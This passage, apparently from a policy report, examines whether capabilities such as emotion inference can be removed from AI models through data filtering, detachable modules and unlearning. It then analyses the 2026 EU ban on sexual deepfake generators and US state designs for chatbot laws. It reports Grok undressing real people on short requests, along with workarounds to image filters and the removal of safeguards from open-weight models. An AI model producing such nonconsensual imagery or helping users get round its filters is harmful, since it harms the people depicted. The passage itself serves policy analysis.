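h_in is the activation vector that enters the layer, E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and mᵢ is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose that for some token the core outputs (0.5, 0.2) and the virology module outputs (0.3, −0.1). With the module on, the layer outputs (0.8, 0.1), and with the module off, it outputs (0.5, 0.2). Switching the module off in every layer is how the developer removes virology.

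This works only if the module has learned most of the virology and the core has learned little of it. Training therefore treats different kinds of text differently:

| Text in the batch | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, sometimes with one random module | Every part that took part |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The module always, the core only some of the time |
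| Unlabelled (one experiment only) | The core and all the modules | All of them |

Turning on a random module for some batches of general text trains the core to work well with modules on or off. The developer also chooses how often restricted text may update the core and the network's other shared parameters. In a test on children's stories, never allowing these updates gave the strongest separation but made the model worse at both general text and the subjects it was supposed to keep. Always allowing them improved both but left much more of the restricted material in the core.

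### What the compute ratio measures

Roland and colleagues report their results as *compute ratios*. They first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. The compute ratio of another model on that subject is

compute ratio = s(final loss of the model) / s(final loss of the baseline)

where s(ℓ) is the number of training steps after which the baseline reached loss ℓ. If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and had already reached the other model's final loss after 6,100, the ratio is 0.61. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as good as the fully trained baseline, and a ratio close to 0 means that it is no better than the baseline was near the start.

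Loss falls quickly at first and then slowly, so a low ratio can correspond to a fairly small difference in loss. Roland and colleagues fit the baseline's loss with a curve of the form

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

If s₀ were 0 and α were 0.1 (a value chosen only for illustration), a model with a ratio of 0.61 would have a loss about 5% higher than the baseline's, since 0.61^(−0.1) ≈ 1.05. With a ratio of 0.07, the loss would be about 30% higher.

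### Stories, virology and Lisp

The smallest experiment used 2 million computer-generated children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million parameters. Four topics each had their own module, and stories on the other 44 trained the core. Roland and colleagues turned off all four modules and compared the model with one trained without stories on those four topics.

| Removed topic | Compute ratio with modules off | Compute ratio with filtered data |
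|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Aliens | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Past eras | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Switching a module off therefore had nearly the same effect as leaving the stories out of training. But the model with no deadline module still predicted deadline stories as well as the baseline had after 61% of its training. For stories about past eras, the figure was 90%. A model can learn most of what it needs to continue such a story from the other 44 topics, so "removed" can only mean that the model has lost whatever was specific to the topic.

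In one prompt, a boy named Samuel wakes to a whirring sound outside his home. With the alien module on, the model generates a story in which he meets a small glowing alien. With it off, he finds tiny robots in the fields. In another story, a boy has ten minutes left before a fireworks show. With the deadline module off, the time pressure disappears, but the story still includes the line "his heart raced as he took his favorite firework". The core could still write about excitement because children's stories on every topic contain feelings.

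In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on real text. The general data were 16 billion tokens of web pages, program code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each contributed about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total, and each had its own module. Lisp stood in for specialised code that a company might want to restrict. The comparison also included MaxEnt, which is an unlearning method, and adapters, which are small parts that the researchers later trained on top of a filtered model. The figures come from the Roland and colleagues summary and are compute ratios averaged over five combinations of kept and removed subjects.

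| Method | General text | Kept subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Detachable modules | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

The modules removed subjects almost as well as filtering did, and needed one training run instead of five. Retraining on about half a million tokens restored most of what unlearning had removed, but much less of what the other methods had removed. Adapters did about as well as modules, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer modules when a customer gets access to only one restricted subject. But when Roland and colleagues switched on all four parts at once, the adapters interfered with one another, and the ratio for general text fell to 0.76, against 0.90 for the modules.

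The averages combine very different results for different subjects. With only the virology module on, the model's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. The general data contained no Lisp but plenty of other code and scientific papers, from which the core probably learned much of what it needed to predict papers on computer security. A developer therefore seems able to remove a subject more completely when the model can learn less of it from the remaining data.

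### What happens in larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping the core and virology and removing the other three subjects. The average ratio for the removed subjects fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest, and filtering gave almost the same figures. After retraining, the smallest model was slightly better at the removed subjects than its baseline, while the largest model's ratio reached only 0.45. They used the same amount of retraining text at every size, so that text was a much smaller share of the largest model's training data.

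Each model's ratio compares it with a baseline of its own size, so a larger model can have a lower ratio and still know more. With a ratio of 0.42, the 5-billion-parameter model performed like an ordinary model of that size after about 42 billion tokens of training, whereas the smallest model was trained on only about 1 billion in total. Roland and colleagues confirm that their larger models are better in absolute terms even at the removed subjects. A law that set a fixed limit on performance could therefore become harder to meet as models grow, even if the methods for removing capabilities improved relative to the baseline.

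The results for the two largest sizes also come from single runs. At 5 billion parameters, the ratio for virology, a subject the model was meant to keep, jumped to 1.51. Roland and colleagues attribute this to changing how they combined batches without adjusting how often the model saw restricted text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises a different concern, that sufficiently capable models might learn a removed subject from the few examples that slip through a filter. Filtering would then stop improving with scale and start getting worse.

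### Why emotions are harder to separate

In all these experiments, the researchers had a practical way to find the material they wanted to remove. Virology papers came from a biomedical archive, cybersecurity papers had subject codes, and Lisp files are easy to tell from other code. Emotional language has no archive or subject code. A filter could remove psychology textbooks and posts that say "I feel ashamed", but a model could still learn from messages such as "Fine. Do it your way." That message contains no unusual word, yet most readers can infer something about the writer's mood from it.

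Removing only the names of emotions from the training data would not be enough either. A model trained that way might have trouble answering "angry", but it could still learn that an annoyed customer is likely to complain. The experiment with the sentiment neuron suggests that someone could then teach it the missing labels with very few examples. A model can also learn a capability from small traces of it in the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* recounts how OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

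O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering suits precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents that can be removed, better than tendencies such as writing abusively, which do not require precise knowledge. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate into harmful answers. Emotion inference does not fit neatly into either group because it is a capability, like answering questions about viruses, but the examples that teach it are scattered through ordinary text, like examples of rudeness.

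Whether the target is knowledge or a skill also matters. A developer could keep a model from learning a particular psychologist's theory of facial expressions, because relatively few documents explain it. The model then couldn't recite the theory, but it might still judge a letter's mood well. Users can also easily supply missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A manager could likewise paste in a guide to interpreting people's behaviour, and the model would need only general reading and reasoning skills to apply it.

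In the test on real text, which is a rough guide to emotion inference, cybersecurity kept a ratio of 0.76 with its module off, even though it had its own labelled collection of papers. Emotion inference overlaps with far more of the general data, so its ratio would probably be higher, unless the developer removed so much text that the model also lost lawful skills.

### Faces and voices

Filtering seems more promising for inferences from faces, which the EU ban does cover. A developer could leave out photographs labelled with emotions and delete captions that name a feeling. It could even blur every face in the training images. A model that had never seen a clear face could hardly interpret one, but it also couldn't describe a friend's face to a blind user.

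A milder filter would leave the model another way to learn the skill. It can learn what a smile looks like from ordinary captions and what a smile usually means from novels. It might then combine the two and conclude that someone in a photograph is happy, without having seen any photograph labelled "happy". The Commission allows a system to observe that a person is smiling, so a developer would have no legal reason to remove the ability to recognise smiles, and the model needs to know what smiles mean to understand ordinary text.

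Recordings of speech are harder to filter than photographs because almost all of them convey a tone of voice. A developer could train only on transcripts, but the assistant would then need a separate program to handle speech and could not use intonation to tell whether a sentence was a question.

There is little direct evidence on this because the language models in these filtering and routing experiments processed only text. The protein experiment shows that filtering can work on other kinds of data, but a database records which organism each protein comes from, and no similar record exists of the mood of everyone in a photograph. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists filtering across different types of data as an unsolved problem. It also asks whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved, as would happen if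 a model combined captions and novels in this way.

### When only some of the data have labels

A developer might not have to find every emotional sentence, because gradient routing can work with incomplete labels. Cloud and colleagues trained a model so that learning to predict the word "California" could affect only one number in the activation vector across several layers. That number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers hadn't routed those words. They call this effect *absorption*. Once part of the network begins to specialise, unlabelled related examples tend to use and change it too.

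Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model learns outside the module. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, with some parameters set aside for Spanish, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish parameters, the rest of the network had learned about as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, less than 1% as many. Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters on real text after removing half the labels. With the modules off, the ratio for restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which had treated the unlabelled half as general text. After retraining, the ratio rose to 0.76 for the modules and stayed at 0.85 for filtering.

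This is the best reason to think that emotion inference might be separable. A developer could label only the clear cases, such as posts in which people name their feelings, and let the module absorb the rest. But Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, so the unlabelled texts resembled the labelled ones. With emotions, most labelled texts would state the feeling and most unlabelled ones would only imply it, and the researchers have not tested labelling errors that follow such a pattern.

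Absorption could also go too far, because switching off a module that had absorbed everything the model learned about feelings might remove lawful skills that depend on that knowledge. If the module absorbed only the explicit statements, the core could still judge the mood of a colleague's message. There may be a useful setting between these extremes, but finding it would require an experiment that measured both emotion inference and the lawful skills.

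Any such separation would have to survive post-training. Roland and colleagues do not know whether teaching a modular model to follow instructions would preserve or erode it. For emotions, the risk is clear because developers train assistants on conversations with frustrated, worried and grateful users, which could teach the core what pretraining had kept out of it.

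## The 2026 EU ban on sexual deepfake generators as a test case

No known method removes a capability from a general-purpose model reliably enough for a law to require its permanent absence. The two newest bans in Article 5 of the AI Act do not require it. They cover software that generates child sexual abuse material, or sexual images, video or audio of real people without their consent. Generating a picture differs from a language model inferring how an employee feels, but these are the only bans in Article 5 that specify when a general-purpose system's capabilities bring it under the ban.

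### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, many X users discovered that Grok would undress a real person in a photograph when given a short request. Ordinary pictures posted online were enough, and the victims included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of 23,000 or more sexual images of children. Euronews (2026) reports that Grok generated millions of sexual images of women and children in all.

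Regulators responded using existing laws. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* describes a criminal investigation in France, action by the British regulator Ofcom under the Online Safety Act, and pressure on X from authorities in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and India. The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X blocked certain prompts in some countries. The article argues that this is obviously inadequate, because users can disguise their location and an image made where the prompt still works can reach the victim's country within minutes.

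EU lawmakers added the ban to a bill already under way, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed to simplify the AI Act. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both wanted to use the bill to extend Article 5. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026, as *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (European Commission, 2026) announced. Parliament approved the deal in June by 423 votes to 57, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December.

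### What the bans cover

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two points to Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activities, if that person did not explicitly consent to its creation. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including entirely synthetic material. Consent is irrelevant to (bb), but it has an exception where national law gives someone a right to create the material, for example to investigate a crime or to test whether a system complies with the ban.

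"Realistic" describes the person, not the scene, so a credible nude image of a politician on the moon would count, while a cartoon of the same politician would not. The ban covers editing an existing intimate picture to expose more of the body, but not changing its background.

The definition leaves out some images that victims find degrading. Point (ba) does not cover an image of a partly undressed person if the intimate parts are hidden and the image shows no sexual activity. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reported that AI images of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie had revived interest in the subject, but the ban probably would not cover them. It probably also would not cover an image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab, an example that Silvia Semenzin, who researches digital violence, gave Soares.

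### When a system falls under the ban

Article 5(1a) limits the ban on selling these systems or putting them into service. An authority would have to ask up to three questions:

1. Is generating the prohibited material the system's intended purpose? If so, the ban applies, whatever safeguards the system has.
2. If not, do the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification? If they do not, the ban does not apply.
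3. If they do, does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this outcome and correct any misuse that comes to light? If it does not, the ban applies.

A capability is therefore relevant to the second question, but the capability alone never makes a system illegal. Recital 12 adds that the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images, video and audio. A company may train a model that could draw a naked person, as long as the product it sells has adequate safeguards.

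The regulation does not define "reproducible", but the word presumably excludes a single result that nobody can obtain again. The second question probably applies to the system with its safeguards switched off, because otherwise a system with working filters would pass at that stage and the third question would be redundant. On that reading, most capable image generators reach the third question, since after Grok no provider could call this misuse unforeseeable.

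Recital 12 names measures that a provider could take:

- data cleaning
- refusal training
- safe prompt design and output controls
- guardrails that check prompts while the system is running
- content classification and filtering
- usage restrictions
- detection of abuse
- procedures for reporting prohibited material and acting on the reports

Data cleaning is the only listed measure that could keep the capability out of the model. The others mostly keep users from accessing it. The list is open, so a provider may choose other measures, but it does not mention unlearning.

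Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably "prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. They must account for foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification, which would include rewording a request. Because the state of the art changes, a filter that is adequate today could be inadequate in two years even if the product stays the same.

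The recital's standard is looser than the article's, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a month to undress real people and stops 99.5% of them. It still produces 50 such images a month. A court reading the article strictly might find that unacceptable, but the provider could cite the recital to argue that it had reduced the risk enough, especially if no competitor did better. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it, so the provider might still lose.

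"Demonstrably" also means that the provider needs evidence, which testing could supply. But the exception for testers appears only in the ban on child sexual abuse material, so a tester who tries to undress a stranger in a photograph might be doing what point (ba) forbids. Using photographs of volunteers who have explicitly consented would avoid the problem, and would be just as informative if the system cannot tell who has consented.

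### The narrower rule for users

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of generating the prohibited material. An advertising agency that makes furniture pictures with an unprotected image generator does not break the ban, even if the generator's provider does. An agency that gets an intimate image by accident does not break it either, but one that deliberately works around a lawful tool's filters to digitally undress someone does.

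The ban probably does not cover private use, such as when a teenager digitally undresses a classmate in a photograph at home. Article 5(1a) refers to use by a deployer, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. Henrik Alexandersson, who writes for the Swedish digital rights group Femte juli, thinks instead that anyone who generates such an image on a home computer directly breaches Article 5 (Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*). But he expects national criminal law to deal with most private users, which the regulation allows.

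### Applying the test to three products

An app whose advertisements promise to undress anyone in a photograph is illegal because the advertisements make its intended purpose clear. Adding a filter would not make it legal while that purpose remained. If the developer advertised the app as a photo editor instead but kept the undressing button, the button would be a user-facing function that makes the outcome foreseeable and reproducible, so the app would still be illegal without adequate safeguards.

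A developer may sell software for making intimate images of people who consent to it. Under Recital 12, such a product should have a reliable way to collect and prove the depicted person's consent. A checkbox where the user confirms that the other person agreed would hardly be enough, since the person depicted would never see it.

A company might run a general image generator on its own servers, filter requests and results, and market it for illustration and design. Whether it complies with the ban then depends on its safeguards. If users discover that the filters let a request through when it describes the picture as a medical drawing, the company has not necessarily broken the law, because its filters might have been as good as any available. But it has to correct the problem once it sees or receives reports of it, and would probably be in breach if it left the loophole open for months.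 Recital 12 suggests that providers who keep control of their systems could monitor misuse, within the limits of data protection law.

Grok, as it worked in January 2026, would probably have failed this test, because users needed no technical skill and could easily produce the images again and again. X's later blocks in selected countries might also have been insufficient if users in the EU could evade them by disguising their location. In June 2026, Soares reported that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women, though some of these may have been too mild for the ban to cover.

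The hardest case is a model that anyone can download. Suppose a developer releases an image generator with a filter and refusal training, and someone else removes both and publishes the result as an undressing tool. That person has created a new system with a prohibited purpose and is liable as its provider. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had asked for liability to shift in this way. They had also proposed judging a system by its functions, possible applications, objectives and training data, which resemble the factors lawmakers adopted.

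The original developer's position depends on what "significant technical modification" means. If users can switch off the filter by deleting a line of code, an authority could argue that the modification was trivial and that the developer's system therefore lacked adequate safeguards. If they had to retrain the model on thousands of images, the developer would have a much better defence. Many cases fall in between. For example, a user can download a small file of extra parameters that someone else has trained and attach it to the model in minutes. Attaching the file is hardly a significant modification, though training it may have been.

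Recital 12 makes some allowance for open-source releases. Corrective measures have to be reasonable given how the developer distributes the system, so an authority could not expect a developer to recall copies that people have already downloaded, but could perhaps expect it to fix the next version. This gives developers a reason to clean the training data, because users cannot delete that safeguard, although they may be able to train the capability back into the model.

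Article 5 applies to AI systems, but a file of parameters is only a model. Alexandersson finds it uncertain whether distributing parameters alone counts as supplying a system. He is more confident that someone who adapts a model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux specifically to undress people, and then shares the adapted parameters or add-on file, has supplied a prohibited system. The distinction between a model and a system could matter here too, since these files also need other software to run.

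Many downloadable tools appear to have no safeguards to remove. According to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026), a European watchdog tested nine of the leading image tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and seven undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% of tools had any moderation. When a plain prompt is enough, users don't need to modify the tool, so the dispute over significant modification does not arise.

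### Is "reasonable and adequate" too vague?

Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, told Soares that the measure is "not a strict prohibition", although politicians have called it an outright ban. In Berdaï's view, it concerns the purpose and use of systems, not the technology itself. That is slightly too narrow, since the second question in Article 5(1a) refers to a system's training, architecture and capabilities. But a provider can keep the technology and still comply.

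The ban leaves providers with considerable uncertainty because its wording sets no maximum failure rate, requires no test and does not define a significant modification. Parliament's negotiating position was no more precise. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* describes an exemption for systems with "effective safety measures". Lawmakers respond that the flexibility makes the ban proportionate. Recital 14 acknowledges that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and justifies this partly because providers of systems with other purposes only need reasonable and adequate measures. A fixed failure rate would be clearer, but it could be too strict for a small developer and too lenient for a large platform.

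The Commission's final guidelines will arrive after the ban takes effect. A consultation on the draft runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final version could help providers by giving examples of significant modifications and of acceptable evidence that a safeguard works.

Markéta Gregorová, who worked on the bill in Parliament, expects the cost to be minimal because most providers do not want these images and already have safeguards. That is plausible for large companies that run their own services, but less so for people who share downloadable models, since few of the tools on Hugging Face had any moderation. Her argument also does not address AlgorithmWatch's concern about developers who take precautions that others then remove. The regulation protects these developers only through general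 words such as "reasonable", without a clear exemption.

Others think the ban does not go far enough. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They found 50 members depicted in such material or associated with it, 46 of them women. Eight appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For another 22, they found "gateway" pages, which show a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to an undressing tool. A ban on AI systems does not obviously cover a page that only links to one, so Shultz and colleagues want the rules to include gateway sites as well as the misuse of open-weight models.

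The Commission is using the Digital Services Act to address part of this problem. Stanciuc reports that on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta to explain how undressing apps reach people through their services.

### Who enforces the test

Many national authorities were unprepared when Parliament voted in June. Only eight member states had designated a market surveillance authority, and Berdaï told Soares that Luxembourg's authority could not enforce the AI Act until the country passed its own law. Italy and Denmark were among the few countries that had passed one.

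In the same regulation, the European Union moved part of the supervision to the Commission's AI Office. The Office alone now supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform, such as Grok on X, and most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Its powers also cover the older bans in Article 5. If the provider of the manager's assistant also built its model, the provider would answer to the AI Office for any breach of the ban on emotion recognition, while the manager's employer would still answer to a national authority.

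Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce the Digital Services Act, which already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Michael McNamara, who helped lead Parliament's work on the bill, told Euronews (2026) that there was a perceived gap in the law. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann write that the Digital Services Act mainly governs how sexual deepfakes spread on platforms, whereas the new ban applies to whoever supplies the tool. That seems a good reason to have both, because an undressing app may have no connection to a large platform. But having both does not excuse slow enforcement against X, where the two laws overlap.

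### Content rules for a capability

Alexandersson objects that the EU now regulates what technology can create as well as what people may distribute. A tool can hardly verify whether the person in a picture has consented, so a provider facing large fines will tend to refuse lawful requests too. He also fears that lawmakers will later use the same controls against other kinds of content.

Just Security considers the shift from regulating content to regulating capabilities necessary. Platform law traditionally assumes that users create content and the platform hosts it, but Grok created the images itself. Removing them one at a time leaves the system able to produce more. Just Security argues that when a trivial prompt reliably yields illegal material, there is little value in distinguishing what a system can do from what people do with it, and regulators should control the capability at the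 model level.

The final law is between these positions. It makes providers responsible for what their systems can readily produce, but it applies to systems and lets companies develop the capability. Alexandersson's concern about excessive blocking remains reasonable. Recital 12 protects uses such as medical images and virtual try-on tools, but a cautious provider may find it cheaper to refuse all realistic nudity than to check consent. Most users would probably lose little, because an image generator that never draws naked people can still do almost everything else they want.

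The same approach would be harder to extend to other capabilities. Just Security suggests that regulators might next examine models that write malware, impersonate particular people, produce targeted disinformation or explain how to make dangerous substances. It says the response to Grok was quick because there was already a consensus that sexual images of children and of people who have not consented are harmful. There is no such consensus about inferring emotions. A provider could foresee that employers will ask its assistant how their staff feel, and the answers would be reproducible, so the third question would apply. But the assistant's safeguards would have to distinguish employers from therapists, whereas an image company can simply block nudity.

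## How different legal designs treat a general-purpose model

Under the EU's deepfake ban, an authority considers a product's purpose, capabilities and safeguards together. American state legislators have mostly relied on one such test at a time. Several of their recent bills concern judging or responding to people's feelings, which is close to the capability in the manager's request. These bills illustrate five designs: a ban on having a capability, a ban based on intended purpose, a ban on a use in a particular setting, a duty to maintain safeguards, and a ban on training a model for a function.

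### A ban on having a capability

California's legislature passed a bill of this kind, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have banned companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of behaviours such as encouraging self-harm, offering therapy without a professional's supervision, and putting agreement with the child above accuracy or safety. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), an official analysis, describes a companion chatbot as one that remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT counted if they simulated a lasting relationship.

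A company would have had to show that its chatbot could not foreseeably do any of these things. Tests can support such a claim but rarely prove it. An industry coalition gave the example of weight-loss tips, which are useful to most people but might encourage a user's eating disorder. The model has no information about the disorder unless the user mentions it. A company that couldn't rule out such answers could have complied safely only by excluding minors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because it might unintentionally lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors".

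*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a 2025 essay, defends capability bans for a more extreme danger, AI that could cause human extinction. Because a ban defined by that outcome would apply too late, the essay proposes banning measurable precursors, such as the ability to replicate without human help. It models this on nuclear treaties, which set thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but the result of a capability test depends on how hard the tester tries, so a law would have to specify the test as well as the threshold. The approach also suits capabilities with few lawful uses better than emotion inference.

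### A ban by intended purpose

An earlier version of AB 1064 was closer to the EU's ban on emotion recognition. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) describes the May 2025 text, which covered AI systems used to assess a child's emotional state, with exceptions for emergency care and for medical settings where a parent consented. Developers could not produce such a system intended for use by or on children, and deployers could not use one commercially. If a covered system was not intended for children, developers and deployers only had to take reasonable steps to keep it from being used by or on them.

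An authority enforcing a ban like this would look mainly at instructions, advertising and contracts. It would not matter whether anyone could separate the capability from the rest of the model. The provider of a general-purpose assistant could avoid the main ban by never presenting the assistant as a tool for judging children's moods, although the duty to take reasonable steps might still apply. Legislators dropped the emotion provision when they narrowed the bill to companion chatbots, before passing it.

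Tennessee adopted a simpler rule in 2026. A chatbot may not present itself to the public as able to serve as a qualified mental health professional, according to the *Research Plan* (2026) of TACIR, a state advisory commission. A developer can train an assistant not to make that claim without removing any of the model's knowledge of psychology. But LexBlog reports that at a committee hearing, one senator worried that the words "develops or deploys" could make the bill apply independently to AI developers.

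### A ban on a use in a setting

Illinois prohibited one use of emotion inference in 2025. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids licensed therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", make independent therapeutic decisions, or communicate therapeutically with clients. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

The EU bans emotion inference by employers, with an exception for medical reasons, while Illinois bans it by therapists but not by employers. Unlike the EU's rule, the Illinois rule is not limited to biometric data, so it presumably covers written text. But the Illinois Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the rule does not appear to bind psychiatrists.

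Therapists have to comply with this rule, and the evidence would be in their records and the logs of the tools they use. A company may still sell a model that can infer emotions. Therapists face the problem of inseparability instead, because the Act allows them to use AI to prepare therapy notes, with the client's written consent if the session is recorded or transcribed. Notes that left out the client's feelings would be of little use. An assistant that writes "the client said she felt anxious" has probably only reported her words, but "the client seemed anxious" looks like detection. The Act does not define "detect", so a cautious therapist would tell the assistant to report only what clients say about themselves.

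Colorado regulates a use without banning it. SB26-189, signed in May 2026, replaces the state's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new rules apply when an automated tool materially influences a consequential decision about someone, and companies must disclose their use of such tools. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) says that the rules cover employment decisions and tools that process personal data to produce predictions or recommendations. People who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate data and sometimes obtain human review, but only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027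 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

California and Colorado also have privacy laws that protect neural data, which are measurements of nervous system activity. These laws depend on the source of the data, not on what a model can do. California's SB 1223 expressly excludes information inferred from non-neural sources, as Horiuchi notes. Colorado's HB24-1058 treats neural data as a kind of biological data, which it protects only when used or intended to be used for identification. An employer who recorded a candidate's brain signals with a headband might have to comply, but the manager's video and chat messages contain no such measurements.

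### A duty to maintain safeguards

Newsom preferred a different California bill, SB 243, which he signed shortly before vetoing AB 1064. According to CalMatters (2025), it requires chatbot companies to monitor conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and try to prevent users from harming themselves, for example by referring them to outside help. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for users they know to be minors. Individuals can sue under the law, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

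A company can show that it complies by using its written protocols, its test results and the reports it must send to the state's public health department. The capability can stay in the model, so nobody has to separate it from the model's other capabilities. The main uncertainty is how good the safeguards have to be.

California's SB 243 requires chatbot companies to respond to users' suicidal thoughts, which their software must first detect. That detection is a form of mental-state inference, so a company that removed every such ability from its model would find it hard to comply. Illinois forbids therapists to delegate much the same inference to AI. One model can be lawful in both states only because the Illinois rule restricts how therapists use it, not what it can do.

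California has since added product rules that do not depend on the model's capabilities, such as limits on chatbot sessions, which a timer can enforce on any model. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that Newsom had signed child-protection bills that include these limits.

### A ban on training for a function

Tennessee's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026), as introduced, would have made it a felony to "knowingly train" AI to provide emotional support, act as a companion, simulate a human being, or encourage suicide or murder. National Law Review objected that the bill would criminalise core features of almost every major chatbot.

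How many models the bill would have covered depends on what it means to train AI "to" do something. If "to" refers to the developer's purpose, the bill would have applied to a companion app whose developer rewarded affectionate replies during post-training, but not to a model that learned to console people by predicting novels and letters. If knowing what the model will be able to do is enough, nearly every developer of a capable language model would have committed a felony. The bill defined "train" to include developing a large language model when the developer knows that someone will use it to teach the AI.

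The bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence chatbot" left out customer-service bots, but the offence applied to all artificial intelligence, so that exclusion might not have protected anyone.

Prosecutors would have needed the developer's training data, its instructions to the people who scored answers, and probably its internal messages. Someone harmed by a violation could also have sued for actual damages or a fixed $150,000. In such a suit, the court could have ordered the developer to shut down the AI until it corrected the violation, and to retrain it. Because retraining often only suppresses a capability, the court would also have had to decide how to test whether the retraining had worked.

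The legislature replaced the bill's whole text with a requirement for a study. The version that became law on 22 May 2026 requires only a report by 31 January 2027, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493*. TACIR plans to examine how the risks arise from the nature of AI models and which ways of reducing them are feasible.

### The employer's request under each design

Suppose a legislature used each design to stop employers from inferring their staff's emotions, whatever the source of the data. The last row gives the result under current EU law, as the Commission interprets it.

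| Design | Does the provider break the law? | Does the employer break the law? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on having the capability | Yes, by selling the assistant | Not by asking, unless the ban also covers use | Tests of the assistant |
| Ban by intended purpose | No, unless its documents or advertising invite this use | Probably not | Instructions and advertising |
| Ban on the use at work | No | Yes, for the video and the messages | Logs of requests |
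| Duty to maintain safeguards | Yes, if it took no reasonable steps to stop such requests | No | Test results and misuse reports |
| Ban on training for the function | No, if the ban depends on the developer's purpose | No | Training records |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Yes for the video, no for the messages | Logs and instructions |

Of the five designs, only the ban on use clearly applies to the manager, but someone has to discover the request before an authority can act on it. A duty to have safeguards could stop the request without anyone discovering it. The two designs therefore work better together.

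None of the state laws described here would forbid the manager from asking. From January 2027, a company in Colorado would probably have to disclose that it used the assistant if the answer materially influenced whether the candidate got the job.

### Predictive and generative AI

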